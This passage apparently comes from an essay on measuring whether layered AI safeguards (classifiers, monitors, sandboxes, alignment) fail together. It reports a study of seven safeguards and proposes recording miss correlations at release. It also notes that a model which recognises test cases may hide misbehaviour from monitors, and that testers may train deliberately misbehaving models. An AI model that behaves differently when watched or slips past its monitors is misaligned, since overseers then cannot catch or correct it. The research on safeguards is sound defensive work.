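The first can be high while the second is low, if each safeguard can be beaten by a trick that the other would catch. Neither predicts the third, which is what matters to the public. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured all three for seven safeguards. Wherever the data were good enough to compare, an estimate built from separate tests of the safeguards was too optimistic about the whole system. The estimate for false alarms was also too low. It put refusals of harmless requests at 60 percent, but the system refused 83 percent.

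The study could not show that any pair of safeguards shared a weakness specific to that pair. Some harmful requests are easier to get through than others, and this alone makes safeguards fail on the same ones. To measure this effect, the researchers ran one attack twice against the model with no safeguards. The two runs succeeded on much the same requests, with a correlation of 0.62, and no pair of safeguards had a clearly higher correlation. Similarly, in Knight and Leveson's experiment, separately written programs failed on the same hard inputs. But the safeguard study used 100 harmful requests, and its estimates are uncertain enough that some pairs could fail together considerably more often than the differences between requests explain.

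Testing on more cases would quickly reduce the uncertainty about whether safeguards fail together, provided they fail fairly often. If two safeguards each miss 1 percent of the same 10,000 cases, both would miss one case on average if their failures were independent, and 100 if they always failed together. Safeguards that rarely fail need far more test cases, as very reliable software does, and someone would first have to write that many realistic attempts at sabotage.

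In *SAGE*, Eslamimehr (2026) proposes that the signed document clearing a model for release should include measured correlations between the safeguards' misses, because adding safeguards cannot bring the guaranteed rate of joint misses below the share that comes from common causes. Developers could test every release on the same cases to see whether these correlations are growing. They would also need new attacks each time, because a new model or monitor may have learned the old ones.

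Alignment is the hardest safeguard to include in tests of joint failure, because a model that recognises the test cases may not misbehave, leaving the monitors nothing to catch or miss. Testers can partly get round this by deliberately training a model to misbehave and checking whether the monitors and the sandbox fail on the same attempts. That would not show how often a real model's alignment fails in the same situations as its monitors. Evidence on that would have to come from misbehaviour in ordinary use, with a record of whether each monitor detected it.
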